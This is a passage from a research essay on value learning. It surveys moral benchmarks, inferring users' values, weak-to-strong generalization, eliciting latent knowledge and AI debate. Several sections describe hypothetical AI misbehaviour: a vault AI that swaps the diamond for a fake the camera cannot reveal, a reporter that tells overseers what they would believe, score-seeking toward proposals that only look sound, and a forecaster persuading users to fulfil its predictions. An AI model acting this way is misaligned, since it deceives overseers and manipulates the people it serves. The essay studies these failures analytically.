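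ICM may also have an advantage on this test because the right answer is the same for every group. A method that looks for labels that predict one another will tend to detect when a model grants a right to 212 groups and denies it to one. People's moral views often improve in this way, when someone points out that they are applying a principle unevenly. But if the model began by denying the right to most groups, the most coherent set of labels might deny it to all of them.

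### What agreement with a crowd can show

The Norm Bank scores measure agreement with a crowd, and the crowd is sometimes wrong. Suppose it is wrong on 10% of items. Three very different models would then get these results:

| Model | Agreement with the crowd | Items it really gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the crowd on every item | 100% | 90% |
| Is right on every item | 90% | 100% |
| Shares all the crowd's errors and adds 10% of its own | 90% | 80% |

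The perfect model scores the same as the worst one, and lower than the model that copies the crowd's mistakes. If the crowd were wrong on 10% of the yes-or-no items in Alizadeh and colleagues' sample, a model that scored 81% could be right on anywhere from 71% to 91% of them. A benchmark like this can show that a model has caught up with its labellers, but not that it is more accurate than they are.

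Adding labellers would reduce random errors but not shared prejudices. For items on which the model and the crowd disagree, researchers could instead show people both answers with the best arguments for each, and see which they prefer after thinking about it. If people usually came to prefer the model's answer, that would be good evidence that it had corrected their first judgements. But this review would miss errors that the model and the crowd share. It would also count against a correct model whenever people couldn't be persuaded.

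### Using later opinion as an answer key

Another way around the problem is to score the model's moral judgements against future opinion. A model that condemned slavery would have disagreed with many groups of people in the past, but it would agree with almost any group today. If a model could predict how moral opinion will change, its judgements might be better than those of its labellers, and researchers could check its predictions against later opinion.

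In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this with historical text. They trained language models on text from each of nine centuries, from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of the time. An algorithm then receives the preferences of successive centuries and has to produce a model whose values are close to those of later centuries. With one training method, projecting past trends forward scored higher than following current values (29.5 against 23.3), but with another it scored slightly lower (30.1 against 31.7). Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and say that the historical models seem to reflect the values of their centuries only to a limited degree.

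They describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress. It doesn't presume which values will win, but its score gives extra weight to closeness to later centuries, so it assumes that later values are better.

Researchers have had some success in predicting real opinion. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, start from the observation that nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, whereas mainly conservatives respond to arguments about authority, loyalty and purity. They asked people which arguments support each side of an issue, and predicted that the side with more support from the first group of arguments would gain ground. Their predictions, published before the next survey came out, got the direction of change right on 68% of 60 issues and were somewhat more accurate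 than assuming no change. They were poor for issues affected by sudden events, such as free speech for people who advocate a military takeover, which was affected by the mob attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

The pattern seems to hold in much of the world. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) used surveys from 94 societies to study 33 issues, and found a correlation of 0.63 between the strength of a side's arguments of this kind and how fast it gained support. The clearest exception was equal rights for immigrants, which lost support despite having one of the largest advantages in argument.

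Language models can also forecast how people's values will change. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) gave GPT-4o the percentage of Americans who had said in a long-running survey that same-sex relations were not wrong at all. The figure had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. The model predicted 69% for 2024, but the actual figure was 55%. Part of the fall from 2021 may be due to the survey's move from interviews to web forms.

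Ghenis suggests that the fall is probably short-term noise, and that AI should aim for the values people would hold if they were richer and had more time to reflect. That may be sensible, but no survey can confirm it. Treating the long rise as signal and the recent fall as noise is a normative assumption, like deciding that a smoker's real aim is to quit. Anyone who thought later opinion was always better would have to count the fall in Americans' acceptance of same-sex relationships between 2021 and 2024 as an improvement.

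The best reason to trust later opinion is that it may have survived more argument. If people change their minds because they hear good points about harm and fairness, their later views have something in their favour besides being later. But in Strimling and colleagues' theory, arguments spread because they appeal to many people, whether or not they are sound.

Scoring an AI on how well it predicts people's later moral views could also give it a reason to change their minds. An AI that advised millions of people could raise its score by persuading them to adopt the views it had predicted. Qiu and colleagues worry that language models already influence their users' values and could entrench today's mistakes.

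Forecasts may be more useful for finding questions that people should reconsider. If a model predicts that people in 2060 will condemn something that most people accept now, it can also predict which argument will change their minds, and people can consider that argument today. This could bring some moral corrections forward by decades. A forecast is less likely to settle whether the sleuth's undiscovered failure was a loss to her, since people who already know the arguments on both sides still disagree.

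## Whether models infer a person's values or surface habits from their choices

A language model might know what people in general value and still misread a particular person. To serve that person, it has to learn what matters to them from their own choices, but the options people choose between usually differ in several ways at once. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain her treatment options, even when this means a longer wait, and all of these doctors happen to practise family medicine. An AI booking her next appointment could look for a doctor who explains things, or it could look for a family doctor and choose one who rushes through the appointment.

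*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to introduce a test of which explanation language models favour. It distinguishes "deep values", which people endorse on reflection, such as honesty, from "shallow preferences", which people simply have, such as liking blue sweets more than red ones.

### How the benchmark works

Suppose a user always chooses an AI assistant that avoids harming anyone and writes formally over one that shares benefits fairly and writes informally. His choices could equally reflect a concern about harm or a taste for formal writing. The test then swaps the writing styles, and the model has to predict whether he would choose a harmless assistant that writes informally or a fair one that writes formally. If it predicts the harmless one, it has followed the value. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model follows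 the value, so guessing would score 50%.

The benchmark involves no training. The model reads the user's past choices in its prompt and answers one test question at a time.

Ashkinaze and colleagues used eleven values. Six are duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice and not harming others, and five come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tradition and security. The language model GPT-4o generated 38 contrasts in surface features, such as formal versus informal address. Crowdworkers rated how shallow each contrast was, whether people would be evenly split on it, and how many interactions with AI it would apply to. The researchers kept 20. When crowdworkers gave a definite answer, they distinguished the values from these contrasts 91% of the time. The settings came from eight fields in which startups were building AI assistants, such as law, healthcare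 and education.

A language model wrote the choices, and people checked a sample of them. When told which value and feature each of two assistants represented, people matched the descriptions correctly in 98% of trials. When told only which value the user preferred, they picked the matching assistant in 91%. The benchmark has 400 pairings of values and features. For each pairing, a model answers ten test questions at each of three history lengths (5, 20 and 40 past choices), for a total of 12,000 questions.

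### What the models did

The nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, with scores ranging from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse overall. The smaller model scored higher in three of five comparisons between models from the same family, and the average gap was 7 percentage points.

On a sample of 1,302 questions, telling the models to follow the user's underlying values rather than shallow preferences raised the average from 30% to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their explanations often focused on the surface features.

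Models followed some values more often than others. They followed tradition, for example, 51% of the time, and tended to follow values they rated as distinctive and uncommon.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there seem to be no published results for newer ones as of December 2026. The models had to answer at once or after an explanation of about 50 words, so the results are weak evidence about current models that reason at length before answering.

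### What a score of 30% measures

In the examples, the value and the habit fit every choice equally well, so by Bayes' rule the choices leave their relative odds unchanged. A model that starts out 70% sure that formality explains the user's choices should still be 70% sure after 5 examples or 40. The results fit this closely, since the average score was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 20 or 40. The score therefore measures what a model assumes before it sees the choices. Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly say that one could view the benchmark as a test of the assumptions models have picked up in training.

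A careful reasoner might treat the examples as evidence for the habit over the value. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that values don't always guide people's choices. Suppose someone who cares about harm acts on it 90% of the time, while someone who likes formal writing acts on that 99% of the time. Forty choices that all fit both explanations then favour the habit by (0.99/0.9)^40, or about 45 to 1. The models don't seem to have reasoned this way, since their scores would then have fallen as the examples accumulated.

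A model's prior assumptions don't have to favour surface features. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on GPT-3 models, using examples in which two features of a text predicted its label equally well. The models strongly favoured sentiment over features such as punctuation.

The way Ashkinaze and colleagues generated the choices may also have made the habits easier to see. They told the language model not to name the values in its descriptions, but allowed it to name the surface features. In one published example, a user chooses between AI systems for legal work. He picks those that avoid potential pitfalls and send regular updates, and rejects those that correct past inaccuracies and send updates only when necessary. Avoiding pitfalls is supposed to represent the duty not to harm,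 and correcting inaccuracies the duty to make amends, but many readers would see two careful assistants, one of which reports more often. According to one description, regular updates may also help to prevent problems, which makes the surface feature a means of avoiding harm.

Telling models to follow the underlying values may have helped so little because the instruction didn't say which feature was the value. When the researchers named the value, in the same exercise they had given to people, models picked the matching assistant 95% of the time, compared with 91% for people. The models could recognise a value in a description, but they didn't treat it as the reason for the user's choices.

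### How little evidence it takes to separate the two

If a score reflects prior assumptions, a few examples that separate the value from the habit might change it a lot. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied models' own motives by training models to assign ships to trade routes. Some models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of egalitarian principles, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them were then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same decision. When the motives later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second group chose profit 92% of the time.

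Baines and colleagues then repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the opposite motive. The charter group now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit group chose profit 46% of the time. The charter model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its motives would not have revealed the change.

Inferring a user's motives from a prompt is a different task, but the AI can use the same remedy. It could offer the patient a choice between a specialist who explains things well and a family doctor who doesn't. It could also tell her what it has inferred and let her correct it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this kind of correction in two experiments with about 450 people each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films. After each choice, participants saw plain statements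 of the preferences the system had inferred, such as how much they cared about emotional depth in a film, and could confirm or change them. Their corrections improved the system's predictions of their other choices.

The researchers could check these predictions against what each person chose next. But a person's later choices reflect the same habits as the earlier ones, so a system could predict them very well by learning that someone always picks the formal assistant, without learning whether she would want an AI to act on that habit when something important was at stake.

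### Whether following the value is the right answer

No one seems to have tested people on the benchmark's main task, so it isn't known whether they would score above 30%. People do make strong assumptions about why others choose as they do. In an example from Wojtowicz and colleagues, a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, and everyone assumes that she liked the small classes, not that Brown comes first in the alphabet. That is a preference for relevant explanations, however, and surface features can be relevant. If a lawyer chose the assistant with regular updates 40 times in a row, an observer might reasonably conclude that he likes regular updates.

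The user in the benchmark is also invented, so there is no fact about what he would have chosen. Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that it is not always reasonable to predict the choice that matches the value, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than raw scores.

Both options in the test also have some moral merit. A user who chooses the fair, formal assistant over the harmless, informal one still gets fairness. If he cares about fairness and harmlessness about equally, he could sensibly let the writing style decide without being shallow.

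Predicting a choice is also different from acting for someone. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 70% chance that a user has been following his taste for formal writing and a 30% chance that he has been avoiding harm. If he cares about style, the formal assistant is worth 1 point more to him than the harmless one, but if he cares about harm, the harmless one is worth 10 points more. The AI should predict that he will choose the formal assistant but recommend the harmless one, because 0.3 × 10 is more than 0.7 × 1. A model could therefore score 0% on the benchmark and still serve this user well. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked only for predictions, so they didn't test what the models would do on a user's behalf.

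With a real user, more data could show which feature drives his choices. This makes the problem milder than Armstrong and Mindermann's, in which every observation fits both explanations. But suppose the user sees the swapped options and picks the formal one. Perhaps style matters more to him than this small risk of harm, or perhaps the formal assistant just sounded more professional and he would regret the choice on reflection. Someone then has to decide whether his reflective view should override his choice, and that requires the same normative assumption Kleinberg and colleagues made about people watching videos.

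### When one kind of good distorts another

A model can also confuse two kinds of good when it judges a single sentence. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models keep moral goodness separate from good grammar and from monetary value. They wrote sentences about 17 actions, from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowd, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. One group of people rated the 68 sentences for morality, and another rated them for grammar. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05 out of a possible 1.

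Some models' grammar ratings depended heavily on the morality of what a sentence described. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. But bad grammar barely affected the same model's moral ratings, which had a correlation of 0.97 with people's.

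For monetary value, Cho and colleagues placed an irrelevant object in each scene, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, and asked the models how valuable it was. Many models rated objects as more valuable when they appeared beside good deeds:

| Model | Grammar ratings and people's moral ratings | Value ratings and the model's own moral ratings | Value ratings and actual prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
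| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The large commercial models from 2025 and early 2026 hardly showed the effect, so it may matter little for the best models today. It persisted in many open models, including some with over 200 billion parameters, and in the value ratings of some small commercial ones. Ignorance of prices doesn't explain the effect, because when Qwen2.5 7B rated the objects on their own, its ratings correlated at 0.78 with actual prices.

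To find the cause, Cho and colleagues compared the activations of three of the open models on 48 pairs of morally good and bad sentences. They took the average difference in each model as the direction in which it represents morality, then reversed that component of the activations while the model rated the test sentences. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between value ratings and prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and grammar ratings also moved closer to people's. Ratings of animals' sizes, which are unrelated to morality, did not change in the same way. Moral information had therefore been interfering with the value and grammar ratings.

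The repair also damaged the model's moral ratings. Their correlation with people's moral judgements fell from 0.92 to 0.68, so developers could use the repair only while the model was judging something else. The three models also mixed up the kinds of good before they were trained as assistants. Cho and colleagues suspect that this is because people ordinarily use "good" for deeds, sentences and bargains alike.

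This matters for value models because an outcome's score often has to combine several kinds of good. An AI with this fault might overestimate the financial benefits of a pension reform because the reform's aims were kind. People could catch that mistake once the accounts came in, but they would have no similar record to check if one hard-to-check good had distorted the AI's judgement of another.

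### Faults that people knew how to look for

Both groups found these faults by varying one factor while holding another fixed. They could do this because people already knew how to tell the two factors apart. Ashkinaze and colleagues could write a harmless but informal assistant, and Cho and colleagues could put grammatical errors into a description of a noble act. They could also compare the models' answers with people's ratings of grammar and with shops' prices.

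Researchers could write a similar test for some hard-to-check goods. Philosophers distinguish succeeding from believing one has succeeded, as in the story of the sleuth who never learns that her project failed. In the test, a user would consistently choose projects that both succeed and feel successful, then have to choose between actual success and the feeling of success. The model's prediction would show which of these it assumes people care about, but not whether the sleuth's life went worse.

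Other confusions may involve factors no one has thought to separate. Suppose the woman deciding whether to leave her job was happiest when she lived near her parents. An AI could check whether she misses them or just the small town they live in by asking whether she would move to a city with them. But if those years were good because she had a short walk to work, and neither she nor the AI's designers ever think of that, nobody will offer her the choice that would reveal the mistake.

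## Training on questions people can check and relying on the answers they cannot

Suppose a value model passes every test that people can give it. It predicts which doctor a patient would choose, finds security holes that reviewers overlook, and its judgments match people's on every past reform whose results are known. Its developers want to use it to evaluate a thirty-year pension reform that no voter can evaluate. They are relying on easy-to-hard generalization, which is training a system on cases people can check in the hope that what it learns also holds on cases they cannot. But two value models could pass the same tests and still judge the reform differently.

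### Two systems that pass the same tests

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a pair. In its example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake. The AI can predict the video accurately only by taking the fake into account, so it has the information people need, and the problem is how to get that information out of it.

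The obvious approach is to train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply the right answers for simple break-ins, where they understand everything that happened. But at least two reporters fit those answers perfectly. The "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. The "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. The two agree whenever people judge correctly, so training for accuracy on these cases does not favor either one. If the AI swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

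Two formulas make the difference exact. Let q be a question and ω (omega) be what people can observe, which here is the video and the list of actions:

human answer = Answer(q, P(s | ω))

intended answer = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

P(s | ω) is what a person would believe about the state of the world, s, after seeing ω. P′(s′ | ω) is what the AI believes, in its own terms, and c translates those terms into human ones. "Answer" turns beliefs into an answer. If a person who watches the video is 99% sure the diamond is there, while the AI gives it a 1% chance, the first formula gives yes and the second gives no.

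Mistakes in the training data favour the simulator, which is the wrong reporter. If people mislabel 10 break-ins out of 1,000, the translator's answers differ from 10 of the labels, while the simulator's answers match them all.

For a value model, the question becomes "How good is this outcome?" Suppose a voter would rate the pension reform 8 out of 10 if pensions hold up for thirty years and 2 if they collapse. The published plan convinces her that pensions have a 90% chance of holding up, so the human answer is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4. The AI has found a flaw in the plan and puts the chance at 20%, so the intended answer is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2. A value model that learned to give the human answer would score the reform at 7.4, and an AI that pursued high scores from that model would look for reforms that seem sound to voters. Belief models are one attempt to get from the human answer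 to the intended one.

But both formulas use the same person's values. Like a belief model, the intended answer corrects mistakes about what happened, such as whether the sleuth's project failed, but it can't determine whether the failure made her life worse. Christiano and colleagues' examples are facts that people fully understand but can't see.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, so none of this shows that training would produce the simulator. They also found it plausible that training would more naturally produce the translator, because the AI already has to understand what is going on to predict the video. The outcome may depend on which reporter is simpler. The simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions and the translator needs the map c, and it isn't obvious which is harder to learn.

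### Weak teachers and easy questions

Researchers can study which way training tends to go by holding back answers that they already have. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI with a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new cases, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. Their measure, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also writes out, is

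performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A student that gets 84% of cases right, when its teacher gets 60% and the ceiling is 90%, has recovered 80% of the gap between teacher and ceiling. A student that only copied its teacher would also get 60% and recover none of the gap.

The students consistently did better than their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. When Burns and colleagues changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

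The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to value learning. The student recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, as Hase notes in *Scalable Reward Learning*. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to AI systems more capable than people, unless researchers improved it.

A student model can become more accurate than its only teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher at 70% and reach 75%, focusing on what each knows that the other doesn't. Hase describes another explanation, a 2025 theory of very simple neural networks by Medvedev and colleagues. In this theory, a large student learns the real pattern in its teacher's labels before it learns the errors, so it can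 outperform the teacher if training stops early enough.

Training a model on people's judgments should work best when their errors look like noise, but their errors about hard-to-check goods may be systematic. If voters regularly overrate reforms whose drawbacks appear late, their error is a simple pattern that a capable model could learn as easily as it learns their other views.

Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem. First, GPT-4 had probably not learned much about the mistakes small models make, whereas future models will know a great deal about how people think, which makes it easier for them to end up imitating their supervisors, as the human simulator does. Second, GPT-4 had read text by people who were good at the tasks, and nobody has written the equivalent for goods that people can't judge.

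In 2024, Hase and his colleagues tried a different arrangement, with reliable labels but easy questions. They trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, using material from third-grade science to college courses. This usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that training on hard questions would have given. Hase suggests that developers may do better to collect easy data than hard data, which makes sense if hard questions cost more to label and their labels contain more mistakes. But the benefit on the same test shrank as the training questions got easier. Llama 2 had also already been trained on a lot of college science, so the easy questions may only have had to show it what sort of answer to give.

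Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, that such training can backfire when the cases a system meets in use differ in kind from the ones it trained on. The simplest form of weak-to-strong training then often left the student worse than its weak teachers. Their remedy uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each. It beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar kinds of data, and it tended to give more weight to the more accurate teachers. This could help a good deal where at least some of the teachers are still reliable, but moving from reforms that people can evaluate to reforms that nobody can evaluate is also a change in the kind of case, and there may be no reliable teacher for the latter.

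### Tests designed to make the methods fail

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that most earlier tests were too clean to be a good guide. They tested easy-to-hard methods alongside methods that use no human labels, including a relative of Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less compute. Many of the methods used a probe, a simple formula that computes a "truth score" from a language model's activations. They trained the easy-to-hard probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge much harder claims.

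In one test, the methods had to identify which of two solutions to a school arithmetic problem was correct. Canavan and colleagues picked one at random and indicated that a character in the prompt agreed with it. This sycophantic cue was unrelated to which solution was correct, but it lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers added extra punctuation instead, and within 2 points when they changed the tense. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the model represents agreement more prominently than punctuation or tense, so the methods are more likely to respond to it.

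The fact-checking test was more worrying. It used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. The two labels were unrelated, so a method couldn't get one right by following the other. When the prompt asked for political leaning, every method's answers fitted the political labels better than the accuracy labels, as they should. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, nearly every method's answers still fitted the political labels better, and the only exceptions were methods that combined many probes. Someone who used one of the other methods to check facts would have received verdicts that reflected political leaning more than accuracy.

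Some methods also depended on a balance of correct and incorrect answers in the training data, which nobody can guarantee without labels. Two of the unsupervised probes did much worse at arithmetic when every solution in their training set was correct than when half were wrong. Researchers can easily balance a set of arithmetic solutions, but they could balance a set of pension reforms only if they already knew which ones were good.

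The last test mixed arithmetic with normative political claims that liberals typically accept and conservatives reject, or vice versa. Canavan and colleagues wanted high truth scores for correct solutions, low scores for incorrect ones and intermediate scores for the political claims. They measured what share of the total variance in the scores came from the arithmetic. If solutions scored +3 or −3 and all the political claims scored 0, the share would be 100%. If the political claims also scored +3 or −3, it would be 50%. The share was below 60% for every method they tested, including some that were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. At 60%, the scores for political claims are still roughly 80% as extreme as those for arithmetic.

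The target is debatable, since someone who thinks some of these political claims are simply true would want them to score high. But developers might still hope that a system would become less confident when it moved from questions with clear answers to questions without them, and with these methods its confidence hardly fell.

Canavan and colleagues used versions of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model family, which had to answer without reasoning first. They didn't test weak-to-strong training or any method that retrains the model on its own labels. They concede that mixing arithmetic with politics is unrealistic. Today's best models might well ignore a character's opinion about a sum. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and combining unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard ones, but these remedies helped only in part.

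Their broader warning doesn't depend on the model. They could see each failure because they had the correct labels. Unsupervised methods are most useful where no such labels exist, but a failure there "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically". Their example is a system that looks for AIs breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If it missed most crimes, its reports would look much the same as if few crimes had occurred.

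### When experts' opinions are the answer key

When nobody has the correct labels, researchers can use experts' judgments instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. A model is given two proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten expert researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Their initial preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Baig and colleagues therefore had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The final set included only comparisons where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Only about one in six of the strongly confident comparisons had a gap that large. Baig and colleagues also limited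 how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the labels on these pairs an estimated 77% of the time.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the label 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The other leading models Baig and colleagues tested all scored within that range.

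As with the Norm Bank, a model could also score badly because it judges better than the people who made the labels. A commenter on the online announcement of *TASTE* doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score each batch of 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or about 10 minutes a proposal.

But some of the models' faults are visible without an answer key. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, though the order has nothing to do with which proposal is better. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall accuracy was 60%, so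 it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Like the fact-checking probes, it seems to have relied on the most noticeable feature instead of the one it was supposed to judge.

TASTE can't show how a model would do on the comparisons that Baig and colleagues threw out, which are the ones researchers most need help with. A model that matched the experts on all 92 pairs would have passed a test of only the clearest cases, and using it for the others would again mean relying on easy-to-hard generalization.

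### What would justify trusting the method further

The best reply to all this is that scientists in every field trust their methods beyond the cases they tested them on. Archaeologists use radiocarbon to date bones that no written record mentions, though they can't check those dates directly. They know why the method works, since carbon-14 decays at a steady rate. They have also tested it on many kinds of objects whose age they knew, and later evidence has often confirmed its dates. Tree rings showed that the method was sometimes wrong, because the amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied, and archaeologists now correct for this. Value learning also has to go beyond its tests, and it would be unreasonable to reject it just for that, but it is fair to ask whether it has the same kinds of support.

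Knowledge of the mechanism is currently the weakest of these. Medvedev and colleagues' theory explains how a student can learn correctly despite its teacher's random errors, but not why a model trained on reforms people understand would apply their values correctly to one they don't. People would most like to know whether a value model's score comes from what the AI believes will happen or from a prediction of how people will react. In principle, researchers could find out by changing the part of the AI's activations that represents the real outcome, leaving the part that represents people's reactions alone, and checking whether the score changes. Cho and colleagues' work on moral and monetary value shows that such interventions are possible for some simple concepts, but they would be much harder for one like "pensions will collapse in 25 years, but voters won't see it coming".

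Varied tests are easier to arrange. If a method worked on 59 kinds of task picked at random, people could be 95% confident that it works on at least 95% of such tasks, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. But researchers can pick only from tasks that people can check, and the human simulator would pass any number of these tests because it fails only where people are wrong.

A better test would use cases that most people get wrong but that someone can check with great effort. Developers could train a value model on the verdicts of reviewers who spend ten minutes on each program, then test it against experts who spend a week. This would catch a model that had only learned to predict hurried reviewers, which testing it against more hurried reviewers would not. Developers could repeat the test with slower and more careful experts. However, a model that predicted what the most careful experts would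 conclude would pass every round. Such a model would be extremely useful, but it would still repeat those experts' mistakes.

Checking results later can catch some of these mistakes. The accounts will eventually show whether the pension reform worked, and the AI could build a record sooner by forecasting the reform's effects one, five and ten years ahead. An AI that had made many such forecasts correctly would deserve some trust in its forecasts for year thirty. The main drawback is delay, because governments might adopt many more reforms on the same AI's advice, each with the same mistake, before the first thirty-year results arrived.

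No later evidence will confirm a verdict on the sleuth. Philosophers often try to settle unclear cases by applying the theory of wellbeing that fits our judgements about clear ones. That is hard to do here, because hedonism and the view that achievement matters in itself agree about most clear cases. People who achieve what they set out to do usually enjoy it. The theories disagree when someone fails without knowing it, and people disagree about exactly those cases. The two theories are in the same position as the translator and the simulator, except that there is a fact about the diamond that someone could discover by opening the vault.

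### Whether debate can supply the missing check

Developers could use AI to help people check more, for example through debates between two models, instead of trusting AI beyond what people can check. Hase summarises several debate experiments in which judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read. When the debaters were humans who had read the story, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser. When the debaters were AIs, AI judges were right 76% of the time, up from 48% without that help, and human judges were right 88% of the time, up from 60%. In a related 2022 experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable language model answered test questions substantially better than either they or the model did alone.

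This is good evidence that assistance can turn questions people can't answer into questions they can. Such assistance could extend the answer key and allow harder tests of a value model. But the judges in the debates lacked only information, and a debater could supply it by pointing to the right passage. One active research direction Hase lists is tasks where the judge has as much evidence as the debaters. He also asks what will happen as models become more persuasive.

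Wrong verdicts are a further problem when developers use debate to train an AI and not just to question it. The AI never sees the true answers, only the judge's verdicts, and Lechner and colleagues showed that each wrong verdict can cause many mistakes. In ordinary learning from examples, if 1% of the labels are wrong, a good learner's error rate eventually falls to about 1%. In some debates, the AI's error rate may never get near the judge's, however long training lasts. Lechner and colleagues also think an AI's main advantage over people is more likely to be knowledge of the world that people don't have than computing power. The theory behind debate assumes it will be computing power. An AI that distrusts a pension reform because of patterns in millions of household budgets may have no short argument that ends in a step the judge can verify.

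The discussions between researchers in Baig and colleagues' study suggest how far argument can resolve disagreements about values. Talking didn't generally increase agreement with researchers outside the discussion, which was 53% before it and 49% after. Agreement rose only among those who felt strongly confident, from 59% to 68%. When Baig and colleagues classified the disagreements, 17% arose because one researcher had misread the proposal and 9% because one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A debate should fix most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, which an experiment might settle. But in 21% of cases, the researchers weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and chances of success differently, so they could agree on everything each project would achieve and still disagree about which proposal was better.
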